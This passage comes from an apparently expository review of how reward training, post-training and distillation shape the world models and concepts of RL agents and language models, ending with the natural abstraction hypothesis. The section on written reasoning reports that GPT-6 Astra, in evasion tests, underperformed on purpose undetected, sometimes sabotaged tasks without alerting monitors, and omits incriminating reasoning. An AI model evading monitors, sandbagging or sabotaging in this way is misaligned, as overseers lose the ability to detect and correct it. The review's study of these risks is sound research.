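*Recovered or Memorized?* (Francisco, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in TD-MPC2 models trained to swing up a pendulum. In six of the seven settings tested, the models' predictions after 10 steps were closer to the real trajectory than those of a program that looked up the most similar recorded situation. The researchers then altered the models' latent states to represent unfamiliar situations and compared the predicted response with a simulator's. After 10 steps, the average error was between 1.29 and 1.61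 in every setting, where 1 is the error from predicting no response at all. This test relies on a linear translation from latent states to observations, so it could miss dynamics encoded in another form.

### Errors that look like ordinary situations

Predictions can look plausible even when the model fails in this way. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) started rollouts of a Dreamer-style model in unfamiliar states. The rollouts tended to drift back towards latent states common in training, while the real environment moved to different states. A comparison model that worked directly from joint positions and speeds became unstable instead. The researchers saw the drift in two-dimensional plots and present it as an observation rather than a definitive finding.

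The drift also undermines the common safeguard of training several predictors and treating disagreement among them as a warning of error. As the rollouts returned to familiar latent states, the predictors agreed more, even though the rollouts were further from reality. When those familiar states also earned high rewards, the model predicted too much reward. A cleaning robot with this fault might start in a room full of broken glass, predict that it will soon be an ordinary clean room, and give no sign of uncertainty.

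Switching to a different controller can expose errors in a world model that the agent's own behaviour does not reveal. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examined five frozen models that generate the game's images. Rollouts looked consistent when each agent's own policy chose the actions. But when a separate controller, trained in the real game, chose actions based on the generated images, the models made errors in object visibility, ball movement and the response to actions.

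### Causes other than reward

Reward may not explain all of these errors, because LeWM, which was trained without it, also failed in some conditions. On the cart and pole, it earned only 151 points from ordinary images. Its LRC after 10 steps was 96.7 per cent, so poor short-range prediction doesn't explain the low score. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider note that 30 steps cover only 0.3 seconds, much less than a swing-up takes. The planner could also be the cause. Vesessook and Yang show in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* that some methods of scoring plans make models of this type look worse than they are, although Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider had already chosen the best of several planners.

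Another experiment gives better evidence that a model trained without reward can fail. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the true state of the cart and pole through a fixed, reversible scrambling function, which loses no information, before giving it to LeWM. With two or more layers of scrambling, LeWM's rollouts went wrong early and it failed the task. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) likewise reports LeWM models of a simulated running cheetah that represented the relevant quantity but predicted how actions would affect it less accurately than a guess that they would have no effect.

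Image input accounts for much of the error in the models trained on reward. TD-MPC2's LRC after 10 steps was 97.4 per cent with the true state and 29.6 per cent with images. Adding the true velocities to the images raised it to 80.8 per cent. The same change did not help DreamerV3, perhaps because the velocities reached the part of the network that interprets observations but not the part that predicts without observations. Guei and colleagues also found that MuZero's rollouts were more accurate for simple boards than for complex Atari screens.

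Limited capacity may have contributed to He and colleagues' results, since their cart-pole networks had latent states of only 8 numbers and layers of 16 units. It is less likely to explain the results for TD-MPC2, which used 512 numbers to summarise a cart and pole whose true state takes five numbers to describe. In Francisco and colleagues' study, models that used 128 numbers followed the pendulum at least as well, on average, as models that used 512 or 1,024.

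The accuracy of a model's predictions also depends on whether the agent chooses its own experience. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) describes how an agent visits places where its model predicts high reward and uses the data it collects there to correct the model. A second agent, trained on the first one's data, could not correct its mistakes this way, and its model's predictions still differed from what happened when it acted.

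This kind of correction works better for optimistic mistakes than for pessimistic ones. If the hospital robot's model wrongly predicts that the laundry corridor is fast, the robot will normally take it and find that it is slow. If the model wrongly predicts that the corridor is slow, the mistake will persist because the robot will avoid the corridor. A strong policy prior can also keep an optimistic mistake from being corrected, as in the junction example.

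Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's comparison can't isolate how much of the error comes from reward. LeWM is trained without reward, but it also differs from the other two families in its architecture and training data, and half of its data came from the random policy used to test all three.

### Predictions outside the dynamics model

If TD-MPC2's rollouts are poor, its high rewards may come from predictive information in the policy and value networks instead of the dynamics model. A value network can learn that a particular angle and speed usually lead to a balanced pole without representing any of the positions in between. Francisco and colleagues trained their standard TD-MPC2 model on rollouts of only three steps. A planner that looks three steps ahead and uses a value estimate for everything later has little need for rollouts that are accurate after 30 steps.

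Similarly, He and colleagues speculate that MuZero's model mainly helps the network represent values and policies, and contributes less through the futures it simulates. This is plausible because Letcher and colleagues recovered accurate dynamics from the Q-values of agents that had no explicit dynamics model. However, those agents had usually trained on several goals, whereas each TD-MPC2 agent had only one task, so its value network might contain enough information to choose good actions without determining what happens to each variable.

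Researchers could test the idea by using P-learning to extract a model from TD-MPC2's value network and comparing its predictions with the agent's own rollouts. If the extracted model were much more accurate, an investigator who read only the rollouts would be examining the wrong part of the agent. If it were no better, the agent might lack a detailed forecast.

### Accuracy follows the agent's habits

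A model trained only on reward is most likely to be accurate in situations the agent often encounters and where the model's mistakes affect the agent's reward, regardless of how much people care about the outcome.

In ordinary work, the predictions that help an agent earn reward overlap with the ones its operators need. A hospital robot that makes thousands of deliveries will probably predict well how long a nurse takes to step aside, because it meets nurses every day and waiting delays its deliveries. But the hospital might also want to know what would happen if the robot drove through intensive care at full speed or blocked a patient's door during a fire. The robot rarely or never does these things, so its model has had little opportunity to learn their effects. The model may have a good record in normal operation because the robot avoids the situations the model gets wrong.

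Watching the robot for longer wouldn't necessarily show how much harm its model's errors could do. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) constructs a family of environments in which an agent with a fixed model behaves identically over any number of episodes, although the harm from the model's errors differs between them. The model can be exactly right about everything the agent does, leaving uncertainty only about actions it never tries.

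## Language models trained to predict and then trained for reward

AlphaZero, MuZero and the Crafter agent all began with random weights, so everything they represented came from their training in the game. Today's leading AI systems instead begin by learning to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then adjust them in a stage called post-training. This usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the network learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning on answers it generates itself.

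Suppose the cleaning robot runs on such a network. The network's pretraining text contains many descriptions of vases, how they break and why people mind, so it probably represents much of this before reward training starts. Training it on a reward for clean floors could then remove those representations.

### The Othello exchange

An online discussion of this risk grew out of experiments with Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs by trapping them in a line. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move in randomly generated games, giving it only the list of earlier moves. A small nonlinear probe could read the contents of each square from the network's latent state with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers edited the latent state to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the new board.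 *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* extends the experiment to seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and reports that they also learn the layout of the board.

Li and colleagues also trained a network on games between strong players, and its model of the board seemed much worse. One forum user therefore suggested training a network on legal moves, freezing it, and adding new layers that learn to play well, so that the combined network would contain a good model of the board. Someone replied that the new layers might not use that model if simpler rules of thumb worked better.

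Another participant expected the plan to fail in the limit of training, because an optimal player needs only the features of the board that affect its choices. The participant imagined a version of Othello with a button on the first turn that wins the game. The optimal agent would learn only to press the button. The participant also cited the chess endgame table, a database that gives perfect play for positions with few pieces. A program needs the rules of chess to compute the table, but the finished table contains nothing that corresponds to a human concept of chess.

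The reply questioned whether real training ever gets near that limit. Developers stop training large language models well before convergence because continuing would waste computing power. Many different networks can also produce the same optimal policy, some using a world model and others using rules of thumb. Asking what training does to a particular starting network therefore seemed more useful than asking what an optimal agent needs.

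Neither example shows that reward training would erase an existing model. An endgame table can do without general concepts because it has room for a separate entry for every position, but a network that plays full games does not have that much room. An agent with the button might never learn Othello, but this does not imply that an agent that already knew Othello would forget it. If a pretrained Othello player learned to press the button, it would never reach later positions, so reward would not directly correct or disturb its knowledge of them.

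That knowledge could still fade through weight decay, a penalty like the one on the weights in MuZero's loss. With a learning rate of one millionth and a decay coefficient of 0.1, for example, a weight that receives no other updates shrinks by one part in ten million per step, or about 0.1 per cent after 10,000 steps. Interference is probably a greater danger, because the model uses the same weights for many purposes, and an update that helps with the button may damage something else.

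The participant who had made the argument about optimal agents conceded that large pretrained models would probably keep most of their knowledge. GPT-5 controlling a robot, for example, would have enough capacity to avoid major forgetting, and its earlier training would have favoured keeping abilities in case they were needed. But a smaller, specialised model distilled from it for cheaper and faster control might never acquire GPT-5's knowledge. An investigator might then look for a concept that the smaller model lacks, or an engineer might try to base a safety rule on one.

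The Othello results can't settle this disagreement because both networks learned by predicting moves, not from reward. The one trained on strong players also had far fewer games to learn from, which could explain its poorer model of the board. Experiments on language models test the two predictions more directly.

### How far reinforcement learning moves a model

One way to measure the effect of reward training is to count the weights it changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published versions of ten models from before and after this stage. The models were trained with seven algorithms, some of which use fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers instead of having the model generate new ones. Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights were unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight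 from pretraining to more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 86 per cent were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.

These figures make reinforcement learning look more selective than it is. Models often store their weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than half that amount is lost to rounding. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their reinforcement learning runs in a more precise format. Performance was identical, but the updates were no longer sparse. Most of the weights that had appeared unchanged had probably received updates too small for bfloat16 to record.

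Small weight changes are some reassurance that a model has kept its concepts, but the number of changed weights does not determine which concepts survive. Mukherjee and colleagues found almost full-rank changes in nearly every weight matrix, meaning that the changes were not confined to a few directions. A network could use a concept differently after a small change in many directions, or keep the concept intact after a large change.

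Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting by testing how well models performed on tasks outside their new training. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation. Reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They then tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

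As the models trained by reinforcement learning improved at the new task, their scores on the old tasks stayed almost the same. When models reached similar performance by supervised fine-tuning, their scores on the old tasks fell much more. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on the old tasks.

The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its original answers. If $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ the trained one and $x$ a question from the new task, the measure is

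$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A curve based on this quantity explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96 per cent in a smaller experiment with images of digits.

The small experiment also shows how reinforcement learning can preserve a distinction that doesn't affect the reward. The network must answer with an even digit when shown a picture of an even digit, and with an odd digit when shown a picture of an odd one. As an example with invented figures, suppose it is given a handwritten 4 and starts with the probabilities in the first column.

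| Answer | Before training | After reward for any even digit | After imitating labels that are always "2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 1 |

Reward training samples the network's own answers and makes the successful ones more likely. In the simplest case, it removes the unsuccessful answer, 9, and scales up the probabilities of the remaining answers in proportion. The network therefore still favours 4 over 2, although both earn the same reward. Supervised fine-tuning on the label "2" is just as successful at the task but removes this preference.

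Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, for a reward of 0 or 1 and under certain conditions on the available policies, policy-gradient training converges to the optimal policy closest to the one it started from. This answers part of the argument about optimal agents, because the starting network affects the result even when training runs to completion. But real networks may not meet the theorem's conditions, and the theorem's distance takes the two distributions in the opposite order from the formula above.

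Reinforcement learning's advantage comes from training on the model's own answers. In the chemistry task, a method that reinforced correct answers without penalising wrong ones changed the model about as little as GRPO, a standard algorithm that does both. In the digit experiment, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the model's original predictions.

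This makes it unlikely that reward training of this kind erases most of a large model's knowledge. But Shenfeld and colleagues tested what the models could still do, not whether they kept particular concepts. They found that latent states drifted during training, and that the size of the drift predicted forgetting much less well than the change in answers did. A model could therefore keep its benchmark scores while an investigator's old probes stopped working.

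### Facts, truth and refusal after post-training

Testing whether probes still work after post-training requires comparing latent states directly. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions in the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families. They asked each model whether simple statements, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", were true.

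Researchers located factual knowledge by taking a latent state from a true statement and inserting it at the same point while the model processed a false one. If the answer moved towards "true", that point carried information about the fact. Maps of these points were nearly identical before and after post-training, with correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 across seven sets of statements in the Llama models.

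They also subtracted the average latent state for false statements from the average for true ones. The result is a direction in the latent state that a simple probe can use to tell true from false. They tried the base model's probe on the latent states of the post-trained model, Llama-3.1-8B Instruct:

| Statements | Probe from the post-trained model | Probe from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 94.65% | 95.91% |
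| Spanish–English translations | 95.18% | 98.94% |
| Inventors | 88.73% | 92.18% |
| Classes of animal | 98.75% | 96.46% |
| Chemical symbols | 96.18% | 95.13% |
| General facts | 82.47% | 80.86% |

The base model's probe worked about as well on the post-trained model as a probe built for that model. Adding the base model's direction to the latent state also flipped the post-trained model's answers about as effectively as adding its own direction, so the post-trained model still used this information.

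Refusal of harmful requests gave a different result. Llama-3.1-8B Instruct refused 98 per cent of the harmful requests in the test. Removing its own refusal direction from the latent state cut this to 1 per cent, but removing the base model's refusal direction instead cut it only to 95 per cent. The refusal mechanism found in the base model therefore did not carry over to the Instruct model.

Post-training kept the base model's representations of knowledge and also added new ones that the base model couldn't use. Du and colleagues found that latent states from the base model usually worked when inserted into the post-trained model, but states from the post-trained model often failed in the base model.

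*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports a related asymmetry in models trained to reason. Their latent states for statements of fact remained similar to those in the base model, while their latent states for matching questions diverged. If the result is general, an investigator who checks old probes only on plain statements will overestimate how well the probes work when the model is solving a problem.

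### What these comparisons leave open

Du and colleagues compared models before and after all of post-training, and also tested versions that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Their results for the final models don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Isolating it would require probing the same network immediately before and after reinforcement learning, with a control that receives supervised fine-tuning on the same task.

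The probes in these comparisons also tested general facts, not the state of an environment in which the model was acting. The cleaning robot could still classify "a dropped vase may break" as true but fail to register that its arm is about to hit one. Its knowledge from pretraining would then survive without influencing how it does the job. The comparisons also don't test whether a model's predictions about such a situation stay accurate through long reinforcement learning.

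The most informative experiment would start with a pretrained model that represents a variable irrelevant to the new reward. Researchers would train the model on that reward and test at several stages whether a new probe could recover the variable, whether the original probe still worked, and whether the model correctly predicted how actions would change the variable. Repeating the experiment with networks of different sizes would show how much greater capacity helps preserve the variable. Shenfeld and colleagues note that they have not tested the relationship they found on the largest models, where developers may also use far more reinforcement learning.

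### What distillation removes

The forum warning about small models concerns distillation, in which a network called the student learns to reproduce the outputs of another, called the teacher. The student usually has fewer weights and never sees the teacher's latent states. In the basic method, it minimises

$$L_{\text{distil}} = \sum_y p_T(y)\,\log\frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}$$

where $p_T(y)$ and $p_S(y)$ are the probabilities that teacher and student assign to token $y$.

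This can weaken the training signal for facts the teacher is unsure of. Suppose the teacher gives the correct next token a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.1. Ordinary training on the text raises the student's score for that token in proportion to $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. Distillation raises it in proportion to $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$, and stops once the student also reaches 0.3.

*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) finds this effect with a 7-billion-weight teacher from the OLMo-2 family. The researchers sorted factual examples into five groups by how uncertain the teacher was. As uncertainty rose, the teacher gave the correct token a lower probability, so the student received a weaker signal. The student's recall also fell further behind that of a student trained on the text itself, so students are most likely to miss facts that their teacher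 has barely learned.

Distilled students also memorise less text. In one comparison in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a teacher with 12 billion weights had memorised 0.33 per cent of its training examples. A distilled student memorised 0.07 per cent, compared with 0.17 per cent for a similar model trained normally, yet the student predicted new text better. Distillation loses particular examples more than general concepts, which may be desirable when the examples contain private information.

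Both experiments used general text, which encourages a student to learn about a wide range of subjects. A specialised controller would learn from a much narrower set of outputs. If the cleaning robot's teacher works at the same speed whether or not a vase is nearby, its actions contain no information about vases, so vases add nothing to the supervision rank of the student's targets. If the teacher slows down near vases, the student has to detect something that distinguishes those situations. It might learn only to slow down near small objects on tables, without learning that vases break.

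Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, point out that a language model's latent states may encode the right answer to a reasoning problem even when its output is wrong. They trained probes on a teacher model's latent states and used the probes' predictions, instead of the teacher's outputs, to train a student model. This improved the student's results on four benchmarks, most clearly when training data was limited. An engineer could use the same approach to pass on a concept such as the risk to a vase, provided someone could label enough examples to train the probe.

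A model can learn from another model's outputs without forgetting what it already knew. In another test by Shenfeld and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning preserved old abilities as well as reinforcement learning itself did. This is encouraging for developers who fine-tune a pretrained student model, but a small student trained from scratch on a narrow task has no earlier knowledge to preserve.

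These results support the forum warning but don't confirm it, because none of the students was a robot controller tested for concepts outside its task. Developers may also miss such losses because they usually judge a student by how much of the teacher's headline score it retains. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that they should also report what the student loses, especially when it will replace the teacher in use.

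### Whether written reasoning stays readable

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Developers use other models to monitor this text for signs of misconduct. The text's readability can change independently of what the model represents. The robot's latent state could represent a vase that never appears in its written reasoning. The robot could also write a clear sentence about the vase that has no effect on its actions.

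In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-authored a paper that, according to Gizmodo, described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. The accompanying model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths.

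In tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform undetected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, so they are better evidence of its abilities than of its usual behaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI treats this as evidence of better alignment. If the flags depended on reading the model's reasoning, part of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

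The overview does not attribute the decrease in monitorability to reinforcement learning or any other stage of training. The decrease also doesn't suggest that Astra has lost human concepts. A model needs some representation of what a monitor would find incriminating in order to omit such material on purpose, so in this case the less readable text may reflect more knowledge of people. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

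## Whether agents with different goals converge on the same concepts

A language model pretrained on human text can learn human concepts from the people who wrote it. A more ambitious hope is that capable agents would learn many of the same concepts without human text, because the structure of the world makes those concepts useful. If so, even a robot trained only to keep floors clean would probably learn the concept of a vase, and investigators would only have to find that concept in its world model.

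This is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It makes claims about the world, about people, and about learning systems in general, and a narrow reward affects each of these differently.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis starts from the observation that most details of a physical system make no difference far away from it. Suppose balls bounce around a closed box without losing energy. Any uncertainty about their positions grows with each collision, until the only useful facts for predicting the distant future are the ones that never change: the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. Similarly, a gear consists of a huge number of atoms, but someone who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs only the gear's angle. Wentworth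 calls such a summary an abstraction, and divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself holds all the information that is relevant far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learning systems will learn and use approximately the same summaries.

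Abstractability has the strongest support. According to Wentworth's telephone theorem, when things directly affect only their neighbours, information stays relevant over long distances only if it survives almost perfectly at every step. In an early test on randomly generated linear networks, the information shared by distant regions of 110 variables had only about 3 to 10 dimensions. This test couldn't address human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

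Convergence matters most for reward-shaped models, where it is also harder to establish. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth said his mathematics did not yet address which agents would converge. He also pointed out that optimal behaviour doesn't require any shared structure. An agent could encrypt everything it observes and decrypt it just before acting, so that its internal states looked like noise. He expected shared structure to come from selection for strategies that still work when the data changes a little, and for solutions that survive small changes to a network's weights.

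### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent's concept must also be available in another agent's model. The two agents make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables, called latents.

As a small example, suppose two cameras watch the vase. The left camera's image, $X_1$, shows whether the vase is broken, along with some glare on the left lens. The right camera's image, $X_2$, shows whether the vase is broken, along with some dust on the right lens. The glare, the dust and the condition of the vase have nothing to do with one another. In the exact case, a variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent for the two images if it meets two conditions:

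$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \quad \text{(mediation)}$$

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0 \quad \text{(redundancy)}$$

Mediation means once you know $\Lambda$, seeing one image doesn't help you predict the other. Redundancy means you can work out $\Lambda$ from either image alone. The symbol $H$ stands for entropy, the uncertainty that remains.

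| Candidate for $\Lambda$ | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of the vase | Yes | Yes |
| Condition of the vase and glare on the left lens | Yes | No, because the right image doesn't show the glare |
| A constant | No, because both images still show the same vase | Yes |

Suppose a second agent explains the images with another variable, $\Gamma$, that also satisfies mediation. If the vase could still be either intact or broken once $\Gamma$ was known, then seeing a broken vase in the left image would tell you that the right image shows one too. The images would then not be independent given $\Gamma$, which contradicts mediation. Therefore $\Gamma$ must determine whether the vase is broken, however strange the rest of the second agent's model is.

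Wentworth and Lorell prove that such results still hold when the two conditions are only approximately true. They also show that, without further constraints, these are the most general conditions that guarantee a translation. If a human concept isn't a natural latent, another agent may still have it, but this theory doesn't guarantee that.

### The premise a narrow reward breaks

The theorem assumes that both agents have learned to make the same predictions about the observations. A narrow reward breaks this assumption, because a robot that earns points only for clean floors doesn't have to predict either camera image. Its model's hidden variables don't have to account for the agreement between the real images, so the argument about $\Gamma$ doesn't apply.

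The condition of the vase summarizes many facts about the room well, whatever the robot learns, so abstractability still holds. Human-compatibility also holds, because it concerns how these summaries relate to people. The reward breaks only the link between good summaries of the world and the summaries in the agent's model. The theorems about agents trained on many goals showed that such training can restore this link for the parts of the world that those goals constrain.

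Agents trained on the same narrow reward may still have to share some concepts. Suppose two makes of cleaning robot correctly predict the rewards on two floors of a building, and rain makes both floors muddy. If whether it has rained can be inferred from the reward on either floor, and the rewards are otherwise unrelated, rain is a natural latent for the rewards. If both robots' hidden variables account for this pattern, both would have to represent whether it has rained, or something equivalent.

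An old objection to the hypothesis is that which concepts are useful depends on an agent's goals. In a forum exchange with Wentworth, a critic argued that pressure is a useful concept only because people care about large-scale patterns, and that it would be no use to someone who cared about the position of one particle. Wentworth replied that the particle's motion is chaotic, so without extremely precise measurements, nobody could predict its position much later any better than they could from the gas's pressure, volume and temperature. He argued that an agent's observations determine what it can distinguish, so it doesn't get to choose which summaries to track.

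The critic answered that the natural summaries would then depend on an agent's sensors. This is a serious problem for reward-shaped models, because a reward that ignores something has much the same effect as a sensor that can't detect it. In a similar case from the AXRP interview, a house has two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that different directions can give different abstractions. Someone in the path of the *Simpsons* broadcast could learn all about the programme without learning anything about the people in the house.

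### Choosing what to keep

The forum post *Natural Abstraction: Convergent Preferences Over Information Structures* starts from the agent's goals instead. An agent can't store the whole world, so it must pass what it observes through a bottleneck. An encoder $\phi$ turns the state of the world, $x$, into one of a limited number of signals, and a policy $\pi$ picks an action using only that signal. For a goal with utility function $U$, which gives the payoff of each action in each state, the encoder is worth

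$$J_U(\phi) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[U\big(x, \pi(\phi(x))\big)\right]$$

The post's next question is when different goals favour the same encoder. The problem is interesting only if there are fewer signals than states and fewer signals than actions, because otherwise the agent can always choose the best action.

A room's floor may be clean or dirty and its vase broken or intact, with all four combinations equally likely. If a robot has only two signals to describe the room, a cleaning robot should report whether the floor is clean, and a robot that repairs vases should report whether the vase is broken. Neither report contains any information about the other. In general, every way of sorting states into groups is the best one for some goal.

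A single goal can also favour unrelated summaries. One of the post's examples has 12 states arranged in three rows and four columns, which we can picture as three kinds of emergency in four hospital rooms. All 12 are equally likely. The staff can prepare for one kind of emergency, which earns 4 points if they choose the right kind, or go to one room, which earns 5 points if they choose the right room. An alarm can send them only a few different signals. These are the average points per emergency:

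| What the alarm reports | Three signals | Four signals |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of emergency (any fourth signal identifies one of the rooms) | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| The room (three signals cover only three rooms) | 3.75 | 5.00 |

The best alarm with three signals reports only the kind of emergency, while the best alarm with four reports only the room. These two summaries share no information, even though the hospital's goal is the same. Two agents with identical goals could therefore fail to converge because one has slightly more capacity. The payoffs were chosen to produce this result, so the example proves only that it can happen.

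### When one summary is better for every goal

Blackwell's informativeness theorem, published in 1951, identifies the preferences that all goals share. An encoder $\phi$ is at least as good as another encoder $\phi'$ for every possible goal if and only if someone can compute the output of $\phi'$ from the output of $\phi$:

$$J_U(\phi) \geq J_U(\phi') \text{ for every } U \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \phi' = \gamma \circ \phi \text{ for some } \gamma$$

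Here $\gamma$ can include random noise, so $\phi'$ may be a noisy copy of $\phi$. One direction of the proof is simple, because an agent that has $\phi$ can compute $\phi'$ and then do whatever an agent with $\phi'$ would do. For the other direction, if $\phi'$ can't be computed from $\phi$, an agent with $\phi'$ can behave in some way that an agent with $\phi$ can't. There is then always a goal that rewards that behaviour more highly than anything an agent with $\phi$ can do.

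A full report on both the floor and the vase is therefore at least as good for every goal as a report on either alone, but neither single report is better than the other for every goal. A model with more information can also be worse for some goals. One that records the exact state of the floor in 20 rooms holds far more information than one that records a single bit about a vase, but it is worse for anyone who needs to know about the vase. Greater capability alone therefore does not guarantee that an agent's model contains a particular human concept.

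Goals agree more if they can depend only on a particular system, such as the vase. The Good(er) Regulator theorem covers this case. Wentworth derived it from an older result in cybernetics whose slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If $S$ is the system and $x$ is what the agent observes, the smallest encoder that is at least as good as any other for every goal about $S$ merges two observations exactly when they imply the same probabilities for $S$:

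$$\phi(x) = \phi(x') \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad P(S \mid x) = P(S \mid x')$$

For example, suppose one camera image implies a 90 per cent chance that the vase is broken and another implies a 50 per cent chance. An agent loses 0.7 points for sweeping and gains 1 point if there is any glass. Sweeping therefore gains 0.2 points on average after the first image and loses 0.2 after the second, so an agent that might have to decide whether to sweep must distinguish the two images. It can treat two images as the same if both imply a 90 per cent chance, even if the walls are different colours.

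This result would be reassuring if the robot had to serve every possible goal concerning the vase. If all its goals concern the floor, $S$ is the floor, and the robot needs accurate probabilities only for the floor. The result also requires the encoder to have enough signals. With fewer, different goals about the same system again favour different summaries.

*Natural Abstraction* adds the correction that the encoder's signal doesn't have to contain the probabilities. It could be an arbitrary label, such as "situation 7", while the policy holds the information that situation 7 means a 90 per cent chance of broken glass. An investigator who examined only the latent state could find the label without learning the probability the robot assigns to the vase being broken.

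### What a shared world can add

Agents with different goals can share even a small summary if they act in the same world and depend on the same means of getting what they want. In another of the post's examples, an action succeeds only if the agent matches it to a feature of its surroundings. The agent can use a feature with four possible values, which works 99 per cent of the time, or one with five, which always works.

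Whatever outcome it wants, an agent with four signals should track the four-valued feature, because tracking only four values of the five-valued feature would give it just an 80 per cent chance of getting that outcome. An agent with five signals should track the five-valued feature instead. Agents with opposite goals would therefore have the same concept if they had the same number of signals, but a four-signal agent and a five-signal agent would again share no concept.

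In a variation, the best summary is the same for every goal with four signals, differs between goals with 5 to 13, and is the same again with 14. The best summaries with five or more signals refine the one with four, so agents with more signals keep the four-signal concept and add detail to it. This is close to what the natural abstraction hypothesis requires. However, the author acknowledges building the convergence into these worlds, and it remains unclear which realistic environments behave this way.

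The analysis also leaves out distance and time, which are central to Wentworth's account of why abstractions exist, and it assumes that agents choose the best policy for the information they have. The examples could therefore understate or overstate how much agents agree. Local structure in the real world might increase agreement, while a trained network might fall well short of the best policy.

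### Shared needs and limited minds

Many goals require similar intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and information, and agents that take the same steps need many of the same concepts. Defenders of the hypothesis argue that this makes convergence likely even when agents' final goals have little in common. They give the example of a game in which players learn the winning condition only late in the game. A good player has to prepare for many possible conditions, and therefore understand much more of the game than any one condition requires.

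*Natural Abstraction* gives this argument some formal support, for most goals rather than all. It assumes a probability distribution over goals in which swapping the payoffs of certain outcomes produces an equally likely goal. On average, these goals favour summaries that let the agent reach more outcomes. But designers don't draw rewards from such a distribution, so this result, like the theorem about generic rewards, may not apply to the robots they build.

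The main objection is that the world contains far more good abstractions than any agent could learn, so an agent with limited capacity will learn only the small fraction it needs for its own goals. Two agents capable of forming the same concepts might still share few of them, because their tasks require different ones. The gas in a box is a misleading example because it has one obvious set of summaries, which an agent would learn for almost any goal.

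Defenders of Wentworth's hypothesis can accept much of this. In one defence, an alien who has never observed Earth is unlikely to have a concept of trees, and so is one who observes it but doesn't care about anything on its surface. But if the available abstractions form a discrete set, with no continuum of concepts that are almost but not quite trees, an agent's goals determine only which abstractions it picks from the set. People could then define "tree" precisely without a detailed theory of human values, though this wouldn't show that a given robot has the concept.

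A generally intelligent agent may well be able to form a natural abstraction whenever it needs one, as defenders also argue. But if the robot has never needed the concept of a vase, an investigator who probes it today will not find that concept, however quickly the robot could learn it. The investigator also has to work out what a concept means to another agent whose goals are unknown, which is harder than forming a concept from one's own observations.

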